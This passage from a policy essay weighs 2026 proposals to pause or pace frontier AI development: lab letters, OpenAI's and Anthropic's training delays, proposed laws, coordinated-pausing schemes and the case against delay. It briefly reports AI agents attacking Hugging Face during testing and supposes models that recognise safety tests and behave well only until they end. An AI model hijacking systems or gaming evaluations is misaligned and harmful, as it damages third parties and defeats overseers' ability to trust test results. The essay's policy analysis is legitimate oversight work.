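The July letter is closest to Arrow and Fisher's reasoning. Its 1,224 signatories, all employees of leading AI companies, wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and did not ask for an immediate one. Anthropic had said much the same in June, according to The Philadelphia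 Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). Such tools would also be useful against a severe but repairable disaster, so the case for them doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause extinction.

By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to use the option. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do far more damage. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The damage would be global, but well below the $10 trillion threshold that Bostrom and Cirkovic used, and people could probably repair most of it.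 Permanence bears on his wish for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, after which mistakes might be much harder to correct.

### What the companies have done

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for a little over two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added new safeguards, according to The Indian Express. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI again paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

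OpenAI also now checks for danger earlier. Altman announced that the company prepares a safety case before any major run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him explaining that older safety policies focused on the release of finished models. The earlier check makes sense because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, when a review before public release would have come too late. A safety case can still be wrong, as the first cosmic ray argument for collider safety was, so outsiders need to be able to examine it.

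Since October the companies have made more detailed proposals while continuing to release more capable models. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no incident prompted the delay. The company is using the time to improve security and alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

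Anthropic announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where Amodei also outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks before training, submit to outside tests and accept embedded evaluators. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the two parts that would slow development most directly. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei has not proposed values for those thresholds.

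On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Their argument appeals to permanence more directly than Amodei's does. They apply it even to systems that share human values, because people might be unable to control a mind they don't understand. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

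Some critics want more than Amodei proposes. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of Amodei's proposed law but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. In his view, Amodei has to assume that careful engineering and moderate caution will make the risk small, but asserts this more than he argues for it.

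### The case against delay

Sunstein also criticised the precautionary principle in its general form. *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) accepts the modest version, that regulators may act before there is full proof of harm. But a rule against taking any serious risk gives no guidance when every choice is risky, and delaying AI is also dangerous.

The most obvious harm from slowing AI is the deaths that AI might have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and his death was as irreversible for him as extinction would be for everyone. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million deaths that AI could have prevented. If we count only people alive now, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.075 percentage points to save as many lives in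 expectation. The one-tenth is an invented figure, but a loss of this kind is too large to ignore.

AI might also reduce other existential risks, so a delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. Ord's estimates imply a risk of roughly 7% this century from everything except misaligned AI, or about 0.07% in a typical year. Even if AI would have removed all of that other risk at once, a year's delay would make up for it by cutting the 10% risk from AI by less than a hundredth of its size. On his numbers, the other dangers are a weak reason to hurry. They would be a stronger reason for someone who thinks AI is much safer than Ord does.

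RAND's Michael Vermeer opposes a shutdown and prefers precautions that would be worthwhile even if AI turned out to be harmless, such as better disease surveillance. These precautions don't delay AI's benefits, but they also provide no extra time to find out whether a superintelligence can be controlled.

However, rivals may not stop. The leading companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by carrying on whatever the others do, even if all would prefer a joint slowdown. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow similar standards. The same problem exists between countries. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, so the year or two he wants could erase the American lead. He would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, but this could make China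 less willing to join the agreement his third step requires.

Neither government has endorsed his plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's development. The White House has supported milder measures, including a voluntary accord with AI companies and a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The new Congress has a Democratic majority, which may help a bill pass, but Trump could veto it.

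Controls can also be hard to undo. OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. Officials who gained such powers might keep them after the danger had passed, and Forethought's example of a permanent world government shows how much harm that could do. The OECD notes more generally that a policy's costs can also be irreversible. This objection is strong against permanent surveillance or a single world authority, but much weaker against a 90-day waiting period, which a legislature could repeal.

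### Which delays would teach something

Amodei judges any pause by what people would do with the extra time. He thinks the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them for signs of misalignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is persuasive about experiments on the models, but governments could have used the six months to begin writing rules.

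Some of what people need to learn is about rules and procedures, and they can learn it without stopping AI development. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that research on AI risks could easily take decades to mature. He suggested that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and revise them as problems appear. This works as long as people can survive the failures that a bad commitment causes.

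A prohibition on superintelligence would leave researchers free to study weaker systems, and it would rightly end when the evidence was good enough rather than on a fixed date. But Dean Ball objects that nobody can show a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one. If he is right, the prohibition might never end. A permanent prohibition corresponds to never releasing the system in the worked example, which is worth 0. That is far worse than waiting and learning, but slightly better than releasing the system at once.

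The July letter asks for tools that nobody yet has and that would make later delays possible. Without them, a government that discovered a serious danger might have no way to slow every developer at once. Developing these tools would teach people little about AI itself, but it would be a much smaller burden than stopping AI, which makes this the easiest of the four requests to justify.

Amodei's waiting period is the most promising source of direct evidence. Researchers could study the new model before the company could use it to build something more powerful, and embedded evaluators would help outsiders learn the test results. But the proposed 60 to 90 days may be too short, since half of the incidents Manifold Security collected took 70 days or more to become public, though companies may have known about them sooner. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is only 14 days.

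OpenAI is right to begin with monitoring, since people learn little from a delay if they can't see what a model is doing. Its proposed measure, perplexity, is less suitable. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which gives a rough idea of the model's ability but doesn't show whether anyone can supervise it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and that the proposal doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them.

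*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a scheme that would avoid some of these gaps. Developers would pause when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor would test several companies' models, and in another, the law would require the pause. The company pauses of 2026 were less demanding because each company decided for itself when it had done enough.

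AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further and suggests capping the risk itself, with independent assessors enforcing the limit. Its example is a maximum existential risk of 1% per month, but a company that stayed just below that limit could run a risk of about 11% in a year. The assessors would also need to measure existential risk, which nobody can yet do. According to the paper, the scheme would take time to prepare and might be hard to run competently.

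All of these schemes depend on tests that a dangerous system would fail. If a model could recognise the tests and behave well until they ended, a longer pause would produce more reassuring results without making anyone safer. Time is therefore better spent learning to detect deception than repeating today's tests, and a pause should not end merely because a model has passed them.
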